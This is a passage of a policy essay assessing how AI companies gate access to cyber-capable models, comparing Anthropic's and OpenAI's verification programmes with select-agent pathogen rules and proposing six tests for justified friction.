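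The companies that decide who gets access also sell it. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued that selective access lets them keep dangerous hacking abilities away from bad actors while still making money from their strongest models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. When an AI company gives a model to one security firm but not its rivals, that firm may win their customers.

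OpenAI had answered a similar concern two months earlier. Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*). OpenAI said it would rely on verifying users instead of limiting what models can do. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was sharing Mythos Preview with about 40 organisations. But OpenAI at first restricted its most permissive model to vetted companies and researchers, and it still admits only approved businesses to Daybreak Red, with a few exceptions.

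Anthropic defended its caution as temporary. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative when it launched Fable 5, and that the safeguards might turn away some legitimate security work. Anthropic later replaced private selection with a programme that anyone with a paid account can apply to.

Commercial motives could make a company's access rules too loose or too strict. It loses income from every customer it refuses, but it also has reasons to favour large customers and hold back potential rivals. Anthropic's rules for security products show how that could happen. An approved firm may apply to serve clients through its own staff, or to sell a defensive product that doesn't let customers direct the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can write their own prompts. This makes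 sense for safety, because Anthropic would have vetted the firm but not its customers. But the rule also means that Anthropic approves every customer who gets direct use of the model with looser safeguards, even those who buy it through another company's cloud service.

Outsiders can't tell which motive is behind a particular decision. They could judge better if the companies published how many applicants of each kind they refuse, or let an independent body review a sample of decisions.

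The select-agent rules let the government, which wasn't selling the pathogens, decide who could work with them. Critics had predicted that a few institutions would come to control the field, but according to CMU Portugal, Dias and colleagues found no sign of this. More institutions took part in the research after the laws than before. By the end of 2012, the government had registered more than 400 facilities and approved over 13,000 people. But public control isn't always fairer, as the US government's order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by citizenship showed.

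### Telling a safeguard from sludge

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls friction "sludge" when it is excessive or has no good justification, such as needless forms that keep people from benefits they are entitled to. He accepts that some paperwork prevents fraud or protects privacy, and recommends that organisations regularly audit the burdens they impose. On this view, whether an identity check is a safeguard or sludge could depend on where it is used.

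Direct File's check looks like sludge in this sense. Zucker and Given explain that the IRS wanted to be sure who was filing because its response to a rejected return might reveal a private fact about the taxpayer, such as whether they had already filed. But people who used commercial tax software could get the same responses without passing such a check.

Zucker and Given blame a habit of passing responsibility along. Security officers don't want to be seen going below a government standard, the body that writes the standard tells agencies to use their own judgment, and inspectors check whether staff followed procedure. Staff at an AI company could face similar incentives, because it is easier to defend an unnecessary check than to explain why there wasn't one before an attack.

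Frischmann and Benesch, who want platforms to restore some friction, compare it to the time, place and manner restrictions allowed under American free speech law. The government may impose these restrictions if they ignore what people are saying, are narrowly tailored to a significant interest, and leave people ample other ways to communicate. This law doesn't bind private companies, and checks on dangerous capabilities couldn't meet the first condition because they depend on what the user asks for. The other two conditions still make sense for AI, because a check should cover no more requests than the danger requires, and people who fail it should still have some way to do honest work.

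Together, these ideas suggest six tests for friction on an AI capability.

1. The company states which harm the friction is meant to prevent, so that others can judge whether it works.
2. The burden is in proportion to the danger.
3. The company publishes its criteria, so that people can estimate their chances before they spend time applying.
4. Applicants get a decision by a known date.
5. A refused applicant can find out why and ask someone else to look at the case.
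6. The company reviews the friction as unguarded alternatives spread, and removes it where it no longer prevents harm.

### Anthropic's programme against the tests

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has a clear purpose, which is to limit misuse of Claude for hacking while letting verified professionals work with fewer interruptions. The purpose of the ID checks on ordinary accounts is less clear, because Anthropic gives itself broad grounds for requiring them.

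The programme is also mostly proportionate. Everyday work such as reviewing code needs no approval, and Anthropic asks for more evidence as the work becomes more dangerous. People it turns away can still use the generally available models and any lower access level they qualified for. The main exception is that individuals cannot go above Defense Access, even if they are researchers with excellent records. Anthropic could assess such people one at a time, though it would need another way to monitor them without an employer.

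The published criteria are unusually detailed, down to which certificates count. Publishing them also shows an impostor what to forge, but knowing the list doesn't make it much easier to get a false entry into a certification directory. Judgments about an organisation's legal environment are much harder for an applicant to predict.

Anthropic sets target times for its decisions but no binding deadlines. It has no target for Specialized Access, and its Red Team reviews are running late. If it misses a target, the only consequence is that applicants may receive a lower level of access while they wait. Granting full access automatically after a deadline would be dangerous, because impostors could submit thousands of applications to delay reviews past the deadline. A safer rule would require Anthropic to explain the delay and give a new date.

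Appeal is the weakest part. A refused applicant may reapply, but Anthropic doesn't promise to give reasons or assign a second reviewer. Reapplying helps someone who forgot a document but does little for someone the reviewer misjudged. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. An earlier version of its instructions, *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, pointed approved users who were still blocked to a form for reports and appeals, but the October 2026 version doesn't mention one.

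One reason to limit appeals is that fully explaining a rejection would help an impostor correct the mistake that gave them away. Anthropic could still tell applicants which kind of evidence fell short, as it partly does when it asks for more information, and it could send disputed cases to a second reviewer. In the base-rate example, about 98% of the people asking for that review would be honest.

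The programme has no published schedule for review. Anthropic revised it in October, replacing a single level of access with three, but hasn't said what would lead it to relax a level. By contrast, the select-agent law requires the government to reconsider its list at least every two years.

That duty matters because a restriction can be pointless when people have alternatives. Morse reports that critics of the select-agent rules made this argument about microbes that a trained person could collect from nature, since locking up laboratory samples of them achieves less. The critics wanted stricter rules for agents that would be more useful as weapons, and in 2010 President Obama ordered tighter security for the most dangerous agents.

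Two years would be far too long for AI models, since open-weight models have recently matched closed ones at hacking within four to seven months. Anthropic could instead promise to reconsider each level whenever independent testers find that an open-weight model can do the work that level restricts.
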